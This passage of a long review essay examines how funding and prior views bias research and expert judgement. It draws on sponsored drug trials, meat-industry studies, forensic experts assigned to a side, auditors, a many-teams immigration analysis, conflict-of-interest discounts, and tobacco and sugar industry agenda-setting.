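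The size of a risk ratio is limited by how often independent studies are favourable. No more than 100% of sponsored studies can be favourable, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of independent studies that are favourable. If 70% of independent drug trials are favourable, the largest possible ratio is 1.43, and a ratio of 1.27 is more than half of the possible increase above 1. For the 500 meat articles, the limit is about 11.5. A field in which most independent results are favourable will therefore have a small risk ratio however biased its sponsored studies are.

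Still, arithmetic explains only part of the difference between fields. In the 70% example, sponsorship would raise the favourable share by about 19 percentage points. The gap is 61 points for the meat articles and 80 points for passive smoking.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each paper classified. The efficacy figure in the Cochrane review concerns results, whereas Barnes and Bero, and Teimouri and colleagues, classified conclusions, which authors write in their own words. A drug trial has a planned outcome and a statistical test, so its authors have limited room to call a failure a success, while a reviewer can choose which studies to trust. In the Cochrane review, though, the risk ratio for conclusions is only slightly higher than the one for results, and their intervals overlap, so wording alone can't explain the difference between 1.3 and 8.

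The results also depend on how "favourable" is defined. If a trial found that beef raises cholesterol no more than chicken does, Teimouri and colleagues would count the result as favourable because an expected harm was absent, while López-Moreno and colleagues would call it neutral. López-Moreno and colleagues found favourable outcomes in only 21% of industry-linked trials, but their ratio is high because they combined favourable and neutral outcomes before calculating it.

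The comparisons also differ in how similar their studies are. The red meat trials at least share a subject and a type of outcome. The 500 articles cover cancer, diabetes, obesity and nutrient content, so choices of topic can widen the gap between sponsored and independent studies.

### Do companies simply back better products?

The main objection to all these counts is that companies may pay for trials of better drugs. They may also choose comparators that their drugs are likely to beat.

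Company-funded trials can show a larger average benefit than government-funded trials without any bias if companies fund more trials of the more effective drugs. In a hypothetical example, drug A helps 20 more patients per 100 than a placebo does, and drug B helps 5 more. Companies fund nine trials of A and one of B, while a government agency funds one trial of A and nine of B. Every trial finds the true benefit. The average benefit is 18.5 patients per 100 in the company trials and 6.5 in the government trials. This raw gap of 12 appears even though company and government trials of the same drug find the same benefit.

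Choosing a weak comparator, unlike testing a better drug, can mislead readers even when the trial is sound, which makes it a form of agenda-setting. Oostrom gives an example involving St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996 researchers without industry sponsorship pooled earlier trials and found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb didn't work for major depression. Both conclusions may be right. Critics pointed out that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest advocates didn't claim it would help them.

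Some critics of the red-meat review object that researchers' convictions also influence their results, for instance when the researchers favour plant-based diets. Nestle accepts this in Food Politics' *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, but replies that beliefs can go in any direction while financial ties always push towards the sponsor's interest. "Always" is too strong for a tendency that shows up in averages. She also assumes that the beliefs of independent researchers roughly cancel out, which they won't if most of a field shares a view. In both meat reviews, "independent" means independent of the *meat* industry, so López-Moreno and colleagues would count a trial funded by a soya company as independent.

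### The same drugs under different funding

Oostrom's study largely answers the objection about better products. It extends the comparison of Effexor and Prozac to many other pairs of psychiatric drugs. She took trials from two large research syntheses, one on 21 antidepressants and one on 14antipsychotics. After dropping trials with missing information, she had 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who all receive the same treatment).

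An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, supplied the data on its website, or appeared in the acknowledgements or declared conflicts of interest. For antidepressants, efficacy is the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half after about eight weeks. For antipsychotics, it is the average improvement on a symptom scale. Oostrom expresses both in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary across the sample, to analyse them together.

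Paroxetine provides a simple example of her method. In trials sponsored by the drug's maker, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. Without sponsorship, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a difference of 2 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a sponsorship effect of 14 points. Some of the data are thin, however, and this comparison uses 29 sponsored trials but only one unsponsored trial. The effect was positive in 31 of the 42 drug combinations.

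The regression does the same for all the drugs at once:

yᵢⱼ = α + β × Sponsorᵢⱼ + γ × Xᵢⱼ + G(d, p) + εᵢⱼ

Here i is an arm, j is its trial, d is the drug given in that arm, and p is the pair of drugs being compared.

| Term | Meaning | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| yᵢⱼ | The efficacy of the arm minus that of the placebo or, if there is none, the least effective arm | Anything that raises or lowers results equally throughout a trial, such as generous raters |
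| α | A constant that sets the overall level | Nothing; it is only a starting point |
| β × Sponsorᵢⱼ | Sponsor is 1 for a sponsored arm and 0 otherwise, so β is the sponsorship effect | Nothing; this is the quantity to estimate |
| γ × Xᵢⱼ | The rating scale and the period of publication | Differences between scales, and changes in trials from one decade to the next |
| G(d, p) | A separate baseline for each drug within each pair | The advantage of testing better drugs or choosing weaker comparators |
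| εᵢⱼ | Everything else | Nothing; it holds chance and any difference the other terms miss |

G(d, p) addresses the objection by giving Effexor one baseline when the comparator is Prozac and another when it is a placebo. If every trial of a pair has the same sponsorship, the baseline completely absorbs the pair's result, and the pair contributes nothing to β. Oostrom's estimate therefore depends on the 348 trials in pairs where sponsorship varied. Researchers could in principle use the same design on AI forecasts if they had differently funded answers to the same question.

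The estimated effect of sponsorship, β, is 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. That is almost half of the average treatment arm's advantage over the weakest arm, which was 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial (the average was 39%) and 10 points more likely to be significantly better than its comparator (the average was 24%).

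The objection is partly right. Without G(d, p), the gap is 0.38, more than twice as large. Companies tested more effective drugs, and for a given drug they picked weaker comparators than other funders did. Some of the drop from 0.38 to 0.17 occurs because placebo arms are never sponsored and usually do badly. But nearly half of the raw gap remains when the drugs are the same on both sides of the comparison.

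Only 54 of the 509 trials in Oostrom's study had no sponsored arm, so most of her comparisons do not set industry against a neutral party. Often, a trial funded by one drug's maker was compared with a trial funded by a rival's. The effect was 0.16 when she used only pairs with at least one unsponsored trial, and 0.25 when she used only pairs in which every trial had industry funding. The second figure should be larger if each company's trials favour its own drug, because changing the sponsor then removes a bias towards one drug and adds a bias towards the other. The 0.16 is therefore the better guide to how much sponsored trials differ from independent ones.

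### Were the trials really alike?

Two trials of the same drugs can still differ in their patients, doses and length. Oostrom checked for such differences by comparing sponsored and unsponsored arms within each pair. Sponsored trials were published about four years earlier and had slightly older patients. She found no significant difference in number of patients, trial length, dose, severity of illness at the start, share of women or dropout rate.

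The effect hardly changed, to 0.16, when she included all these characteristics in the regression. It was 0.19, with a wide margin of error, when she compared only arms with the same drug, pair and dose and with patients similar in age, sex and severity. She also used each trial's characteristics to predict how well its drug should have done. Sponsored arms had almost no predicted advantage, so the design choices she could observe explain about 4% of the effect. But the interval around that estimate reaches 45%, and her data don't include how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

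The gap could also arise because sponsored trials tend to be earlier. Regulators approve drugs that did well in their first trials, and some of them did so by chance, so later trials will tend to show worse results whoever pays for them. Limiting the sample to trials published after approval lowered the effect to 0.15, so chance successes in early trials explain only a little of the gap.

The estimate is less stable in other respects. It falls to 0.10 when arms are weighted by number of patients, which suggests that smaller trials have larger gaps. It is 0.22 for antidepressants and 0.09 for antipsychotics, and the second figure isn't distinguishable from zero. The direction is fairly secure, but these results don't justify applying "half the advantage" to drugs in general.

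### Trials that never appeared

If the trials were so alike, the funding effect must have arisen after the researchers had collected the data. Oostrom also had results from 77 unpublished trials, which the earlier syntheses had obtained from registries, regulators and drug companies. Among sponsored arms, an extra standard deviation of efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication, compared with 3 points among unsponsored arms, an estimate that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

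The sponsorship effect was reversed in the unpublished trials. Among those not registered in advance, a drug did about 0.18 standard deviations worse when its maker sponsored the trial than when it did not. One would expect this if companies had published their good results and withheld their bad ones.

How much of the gap this explains depends on how many other trials are missing. Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found that her sample included results for only 23% of them, so she tried different assumptions about the rest.

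| Assumption | How far the sponsorship effect falls |
|---|---|
| The 77 unpublished trials are the only ones missing | 20% |
| Each of the 77 stands for four trials like it | about 50% |
| Every trial in the sample stands for four, and all the extra ones resemble the 77 | about 90% |

The first assumption is surely too low, since so many registered trials have no results. The last one is hard to believe in full. It counts each unpublished trial 19 times and assumes that every missing trial looks like the few that came to light, although some trials go unreported for harmless reasons, such as recruiting too few patients. It also applies the rate at which trials went missing from 2006 to 2010 to trials that go back to the 1970s. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect, but warns that the estimates have large margins of error. It seems reasonable to conclude that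 publication bias explains half or more of the effect.

Publication bias would also explain why sponsored studies pass the standard quality checks in the Cochrane review. If it is the main cause, each published trial can be sound, and the problem lies in the unpublished trials.

### What changed after preregistration

In 2005 the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) began to publish trials only if the researchers had entered them in a public registry before enrolling patients. If unpublished trials cause most of the gap between sponsored and independent studies, this preregistration rule should have narrowed it, because anyone can now see that a trial began and its results were never published.

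Oostrom estimates that the gap narrowed from 0.22 for trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 for later ones, a statistically significant difference. She also compares preregistered trials directly with the others, and finds an effect of almost exactly zero for the preregistered trials and 0.19 for the rest. This comparison is weaker, partly because only 12% of the arms belong to preregistered trials.

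It is hard to attribute all of the decline in the gap to preregistration. A 2007 US law required researchers to report the results of many trials, and expectations about openness were changing at the same time. The gap had also been shrinking earlier, since leaving out trials from before 1991 lowers the overall effect from 0.17 to 0.10. About three quarters of preregistered trials still report no results, so if missing trials were the only cause of the gap, it should have shrunk less than it did. Perhaps registration also makes it harder to change a trial's outcome measure halfway through, but this can't be tested with Oostrom's data.

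### Which person made which choice

Oostrom's data contain doses, dates and outcomes, but no record of anyone's decisions. Suppose a drug does badly in a trial sponsored by its maker, and the result is never published. The company may have forbidden publication (overt pressure), or the lead researcher may have put off writing the article because she hoped for another contract (anticipation). Or she may have been busy and thought a failed trial too dull to write up. Rejection by journals is a less likely explanation, because most of the trials with weak results in Oostrom's sample were published.

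It is also unclear why researchers in the meat studies chose their comparisons. A researcher who compares beef with chicken may be following a sponsor's wishes, guessing at them, or studying what she thinks people would eat if they gave up beef. Only three of the 63 meat-funded articles that Teimouri and colleagues found declared that the sponsor had taken an active part in the design or analysis, so either sponsors rarely took part or authors rarely disclosed it.

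## Controlled experiments on experts with a client or a prior view

An experimenter can separate anticipation from selection by randomly assigning experts to clients. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues did this with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). They paid the experts to assess the same group of sex offenders but deceived them about which side of a legal case had hired them. The task resembles forecasting because the experts judged how likely each offender was to commit another crime.

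### Same files, different clients

Some US states can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end if they are considered too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defence may each hire experts for these cases. In an earlier study of 23 Texas trials, Murrie's group found that the prosecution's experts gave much higher scores than the defence's. But attorneys look for experts who will help their case, so selection alone could have produced that gap. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that only a true experiment can show whether experts also shift their opinions once one side has hired them.

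Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers set up the deception. They offered free training in two risk-assessment instruments to experts who would come back to score case files for $100 each. The training attracted 118 people from 15 states, and 108 returned three weeks later. Each then spent 15 minutes with a retired lawyer who was secretly working for the researchers. He told half of them that he represented the defence and the other half that he represented the prosecution.

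His remarks were only mildly partisan. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog post about the study, when he spoke as a defence attorney, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. When he spoke as a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He also hinted to both groups that good work could lead to more work. The experts then scored up to four files, the same for everyone. Four experts guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded their scores.

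One of the instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has a maximum score of 40 and relies heavily on the expert's judgement, such as whether an offender is "glib". The other, the Static-99R, has a maximum of 12 and is more structured. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect sizes for both instruments. An effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The last column of the table converts d into a probability, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The probability would be 50% if the client made no difference.

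| Instrument | Effect size, d | Chance that a random prosecution expert gives a higher score than a random defence expert |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R (more subjective) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R (more structured) | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

Scores differed more between the two sides on the PCL-R, the more subjective instrument. Prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher than defence experts did in each of the three main files. The fourth file described a man so low in psychopathy that defence experts had little room to score him lower. The Static-99R differences were statistically significant in one file at most. This fits the idea that structure limits a client's influence, but the two instruments measure different things, so structure may not be the only reason.

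The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate a courtroom. The prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Comparing these two figures probably exaggerates the client's influence, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. On one file, the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35. An average gap of three points between the sides, with effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85, implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 to 5.5 points within each side. With that much spread, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher in 11% to 22% of pairs even if the client had no influence.

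### What random assignment rules out

The researchers randomly assigned experts to sides, so neither attorneys nor experts could choose someone sympathetic to work with. If selection were the only cause of the gap in real trials, the gap should have disappeared here. Agenda-setting can't explain it either, because everyone answered the same questions about the same files. Nor can publication bias, because the researchers collected the scores themselves.

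Anticipation is therefore the most likely explanation, though the experiment does not fully isolate it. The lawyer gave each group an argument as well as a client, and some experts may have found the argument persuasive. An experiment on AI forecasters could avoid this problem by changing only the sponsor's name. Murrie and colleagues had no group that worked for a neutral party such as a court, so we can't tell from their results whether prosecution experts scored too high, defence experts scored too low, or both.

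Selection still happens in real cases, and experts do some of it themselves. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whose death penalty cases they would accept. Most (140) would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would accept no such cases at all. Another 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. They opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did. Nobody would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. A court may therefore hear from an expert who leaned towards one side before the case began and moved further towards it after being hired.

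The experts in Murrie's experiment mostly thought that other people were at risk of bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and experienced evaluators suspected beginners. The researchers found no characteristic that predicted which experts had favored the side that hired them. Each expert worked for only one side, so nobody knows what scores any of them would have given for the other. Murrie cautioned in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert's scores showed bias.

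### Later experiments with expert witnesses

The deception would be hard to repeat on the same profession. Boccaccini joked that even if a follow-up study involved no deception, "nobody's going to believe it". Later researchers have mostly used openly hypothetical cases, with mixed results.

McAuliff and Arter (2016) gave 25 experts a transcript of a police interview with a child who was allegedly a victim of abuse. Those working for the prosecution made a larger share of pro-prosecution statements about it (effect size 0.84). Despite its headline, Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reports the conclusion that experts may be more likely to favour their own side when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed. This makes sense if a client mainly influences judgements that could reasonably go either way.

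Other researchers found smaller effects or none. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that Sauerland and colleagues biased participants with letters from the defence or the prosecution, but Arbiyah and colleagues failed to do so with the same materials. Otzipka and Volbert then tested 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Participants read about an alleged case of child sexual abuse and rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 20 for those working for the defence, 27 for those working for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

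Participants also listed the evidence they found most compelling. Those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, though the difference was small and only just statistically significant. Half of the participants had entered the evidence in a table and compared it with three competing explanations, but this structured method did not noticeably reduce the lean toward their own side.

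Short found that 82 participants who read a police interrogation tended to side with the party whose materials they had received. In a second experiment, reminding people of an expert witness's duties made no detectable difference, but the experiment had 38 participants and could have missed a useful improvement.

These experiments support the direction of Murrie's result more than its size. Murrie's participants were practising experts who thought they were doing a real job and might get more work. A student or psychologist who knows the client is imaginary has less reason to please the client.

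### Paying people to be right

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first checked whether professional auditors lean towards a client. They then tested whether paying for accuracy removes a client's influence, as it should if the influence is deliberate.

In one experiment, 139 auditors at a large firm judged five accounting problems with no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group. This difference appeared even though the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias".

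Two further experiments, each with 112 members of the public, included the accuracy payments. In groups of four, participants played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents read the same information about the company and advised their clients. They were then told to write a private valuation, which only the experimenters would see, and to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private valuation was within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

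| Average private valuation | Experiment that varied how agents were paid | Experiment that varied how well agents knew their clients |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Professors | $14 million | $14 million |
| Buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |

The reward did not remove the agents' bias toward their clients. Agents were biased even when they received a fixed fee and gained nothing from a better deal for their client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between fixed fees, payment by results and the prospect of future business. However, each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

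The agents seem to have believed their valuations, and an incentive to be accurate can't do much for people who don't know how biased they are. In the experiment on payment, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.1 million. Their valuations were actually roughly $3 million to $4 million away from the professors'. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

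The accuracy payment did not eliminate the agents' lean, but it may have reduced it. The experiments could not test this because every agent could earn the payment. The payment was also small, and the agents valued only one company and got no feedback. Someone who makes many forecasts and sees how they turn out might learn to correct a lean. The agents had also seen their client's own valuation and may have used it as a starting point, though the lean remained when Moore and colleagues adjusted for this. *Are Business Valuators Biased?*, by Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues, reports a related pair of experiments with 331 participants and found that both starting figures and a client's interests can influence business valuators.

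### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Researchers' prior beliefs can also bias their conclusions. Experimenters can't assign political views at random, but they can give many researchers the same data and question and see whether their views predict their answers. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke did this with 158 researchers in 71 teams, asking them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then built 1,253 statistical models of their own. The models' estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

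Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used these results to test for political bias. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. The raw averages differed little, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means immigration increases support for social programmes. Adjusting for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines increased the gap from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008). The adjusted gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all adjusted estimates.

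They traced much of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge survey questions about different programmes into one measure
- whether to measure immigration by the foreign-born share of the population or by net migration per year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of the data by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

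Each choice is defensible, and none mattered much on its own. Borjas and Breznau calculate that the combinations account for 68% of the gap. That may be too high, because they predicted each combination's result by averaging the models that used it. If only one team used a combination, the prediction is that team's own average.

The organisers' original analysis found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau reply that this analysis held the teams' modelling choices constant, which would hide any effect that political views have through those choices. A study of whether clients influence valuers would have the same problem if it compared only valuers who had made the same assumptions. The argument is good, and it applies equally to forecasts that depend on a choice of data and model.

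### The result that depended on four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, but concluded that the finding was a statistical artefact. They mainly object to the adjustment for academic discipline, which compares teams with others of the same disciplinary make-up. Borjas and Breznau had defined the categories so finely that some contained a single team. With no other team for comparison, such a team drops out of the estimate, as some drug pairs did in Oostrom's study.

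The original coding, which Auspurg and Brüderl call an error, dropped four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they changed the coding to include those teams, the link between political views and results was no longer statistically significant. They also point out that Borjas and Breznau used a different outcome variable and weighting from an earlier paper on the same data. With the earlier paper's choices, the link was again statistically indistinguishable from zero.

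The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* also objects that it is unusual for a link to be close to zero in the raw data and appear only after an adjustment, and that this often means the model is wrong. The link could still be real if, for example, sociologists were more pro-immigration than other researchers but had also learned methods that give lower estimates, so that the two tendencies cancelled out in the raw averages. Borjas and Breznau argue that a discipline can shape both political views and methods, but according to Auspurg and Brüderl, they don't explain why this would hide a link.

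Both pairs of researchers ran many alternative models and got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 combinations of the choices in their own analyses and found a significant link in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of p below 0.1. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models with different controls, discipline codes and weights, and found no significant link in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

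Neither percentage is the probability that political bias exists, because whoever draws up the list of models decides how often each disputed choice appears, and many models of the same 71 teams are not independent evidence. An analyst testing for bias therefore has the same kind of freedom that the test is meant to investigate.

The comment is more convincing on the narrow question of robustness. A finding that depends on leaving out four of 71 teams is weak evidence, particularly when those teams' results point the other way. But with only nine anti-immigration teams, failing to find a significant link does not show that political views have no influence. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory and say their confidence intervals run from small effects to large ones.

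It isn't clear which answer a pro-immigration researcher would prefer. A commenter on the blog post said that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it reduces support for social programmes. Anyone testing forecasts for a funding effect needs to decide in advance which direction would suit each funder, how to code the groups and which adjustments to make. Otherwise they can make these choices after seeing which ones produce a bias.

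### Do readers already correct for funding?

Biased research would do less harm if readers allowed for the bias. To measure how much readers do this, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of the US public in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. Participants read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, and said how this changed their trust.

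Learning of a conflict of interest reduced readers' trust in a paper by 28% on average. Barrios and colleagues estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict. This discount is larger than the fall in trust because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted. As a simplified example, suppose a paper without a conflict is worth 100, a conflicted one is worth 61, and readers expect 39% of papers to be conflicted (the share that Barrios and colleagues found in a leading economics journal). A paper of unknown status is then worth about 85, and learning that it is conflicted lowers its value to 61, a fall of 28%.

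The size of a payment made little difference to trust, which fell by 37% when an author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. Control over the research mattered more. Trust fell by 52% if a company had supplied private data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% if it had given up that right. Economists also tended to be more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialism. Specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms, reduced their trust less than finance specialists did when the author was an expert witness in an antitrust case, and more when the author was a financial consultant.

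Readers therefore do correct for funding when someone tells them about it, usually in a sensible direction. Fabo and colleagues found that economists affiliated with central banks reported larger benefits from central banks' bond purchases than other economists did. Barrios and colleagues calculate that a reader who knew the size of that bias should reduce trust by about as much as their participants did. This is one case, so it can't show that a 39% discount is right for economics in general.

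The survey may also overstate how strongly readers react to conflicts of interest in practice, because participants knew it was about conflicts before they saw one. Barrios and colleagues mention a study of a list of important new research for family doctors, where disclosing an author's conflict made a paper only 7% to 16.5% less likely to be included. They suspect that colleagues are reluctant to penalise powerful authors, but people may also react less to conflicts when nobody is asking about them.

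Even an attentive reader can't remove a bias just by trusting the biased source less. Suppose an independent forecaster predicts that home batteries will get 10% cheaper each year, and a forecaster paid by the battery maker predicts 20%. A reader who weights the two forecasts equally will expect 15%, and one who gives the company's forecast 61% of the weight of the independent one will expect 13.8%. If the independent forecast is right, the lower weight removes only about a quarter of the error. To remove the rest, the reader would need to know the direction and size of the bias in the company's forecast.

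Discounting funded research can also make readers less accurate if the funder has influenced which questions researchers study. For example, a reader who discounts a battery maker's accurate report on cell prices becomes less confident in a true figure and still learns nothing about installation costs.

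## Documents, topic counts and interviews: what gets studied and what goes unsaid

Comparisons of published results miss research that nobody commissioned or proposed. Researchers have therefore looked for these gaps in companies' internal papers, in counts of the topics that industry money supports, and in interviews with analysts who depend on grants. These sources show more about what funders want and how their money influences research than comparisons of drug trials do, but much less about the size of the effect.

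### Sound research on other causes of disease

The fullest record of agenda-setting comes from the tobacco industry's internal documents. US legal cases in the 1990s led to the publication of over 70 million pages of them, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took money from the alcohol industry early in their careers.

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, uses tobacco documents to describe a programme that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds began in 1979, which spent about $45 million on medical research. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped choose the recipients. The projects mostly concerned how chronic diseases develop, not the effects of smoking. One recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad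 cow disease. The company hoped the programme would give it evidence and expert witnesses for court.

Prusiner's discovery was real, but sound research on other causes of disease still helps a cigarette maker, because a juror who has heard about genes, viruses and asbestos may hesitate to blame cigarettes for one man's lung cancer.

Other industries have also funded research that draws attention to what customers do and away from what the company sells. In their 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention Coca-Cola's funding of research on inactivity and obesity, and fossil fuel companies' sponsorship of work on personal carbon footprints. They also describe documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual reality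 headsets, because it might attract regulators. Meta replied that any deletions of data would have protected minors' privacy. If the employees are right, there is no suppressed study to find, because the researchers never collected the data.

Internal documents are the best evidence of a funder's motive, but few industries have had to release theirs. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, a re-examination of research on second-hand smoke, points out that researchers can trace the industry's methods only because millions of pages are public. So we know most about an industry with a deadly product and many lawyers. Other funders may behave better, or they may have kept their documents private.

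### The sugar review and the historians' reply

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, paid nutrition researchers at Harvard $6,500 (roughly $50,000 in 2016 money) to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reconstructs the arrangement from archived letters. The foundation set the review's aim, supplied articles for it and read drafts, and its research director told the researchers that the result was what the foundation had in mind. The review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, played down the evidence against sugar, recommended changes to fat and cholesterol in the diet, and did not mention the foundation's money.

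Johns and Oppenheimer replied in *Was There Ever Really a "Sugar Conspiracy"?* (2018) that nutrition researchers then commonly took money from food companies, and that journals did not yet expect authors to declare it. The Harvard group also had scientific reasons to suspect fat, which it had been studying for years.

This is a good answer to the charge that the Harvard researchers were unusually corrupt, but it does less to show that sugar money didn't bias the literature, because an ordinary practice can still do that. If the researchers already blamed fat, the foundation didn't need to change their minds. It could use selection, paying people who agreed with it to write a long article in a leading journal. Because the foundation read drafts, the researchers may also have anticipated what it wanted or faced overt pressure. The letters don't show what the review would have concluded without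 the payment. Better evidence would be what the same researchers wrote before 1965 and what reviewers without sugar money concluded from the same studies.

The dispute also shows how a well-chosen case can mislead. Anyone who reads the sugar industry's files will find executives who were pleased to see fat blamed. Dairy companies had the opposite interest, and someone who read only their files might instead find an effort to defend butter. One review, however well documented, can't show how often funding changed reviewers' conclusions. To estimate that, a historian would need to know how many reviews the sugar industry paid for, how many of those reached conclusions it didn't want, and how many unpaid reviewers also blamed fat.

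### Counting topics

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence on research agendas across different fields. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research on products, processes or activities that could be sold, according to the University of Sydney (2018), where the team worked.

Medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot of money, while food companies typically fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, according to Fabbri in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. This makes commercial sense because a food company can add a vitamin to its breakfast cereal and advertise it, while advice to eat more vegetables doesn't promote any one company's product. Fabbri and her colleagues concluded that corporate interests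 can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health. Corporations and Health Watch's *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* reports that they recommended more money for independent research and better disclosure.

A scoping review maps what people have studied, and researchers are more likely to study a field where they already suspect a problem. The figure of 19 out of 36 therefore doesn't mean that industry skews about half of all research agendas. The other 17 articles may have asked different questions.

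In another study, Fabbri and colleagues counted the topics of projects that the food industry had sponsored. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. These figures suggest a motive, but they need to be compared with the topics that independent funders chose. If independent funders also sponsored four times as many projects on exercise as on processed food, the industry's money would have added research without changing the balance between the two topics.

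The same article reports a similar pattern in drug trials. According to a 2006 overview, most industry-funded trials compared a company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. None of those designs can show that a competitor's drug works better, however carefully researchers run the trial.

Some researchers have found that industry money skews what universities study, and others that it makes no significant difference. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* criticises the methods on both sides. Many of these researchers relied on surveys and interviews, but a scientist may not notice outside influences on her choice of topic. They also looked for direct links to companies, which misses influence on scientists without such links. They would have missed the influence on the cardiologists who adopted the quick test for heart drugs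 without taking industry money.

### Ties to technology companies

Two recent counts measure how closely academic research on technology is connected to the companies it concerns. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who, in the previous three to five years, had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written a paper with their employees. The period depended on how far back each journal asks authors to declare their interests.

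| Type of tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any tie that a reader could find somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Any tie, including those in public records | 49% |

About 145 papers therefore had a tie, and roughly 85 of them did not reveal it. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

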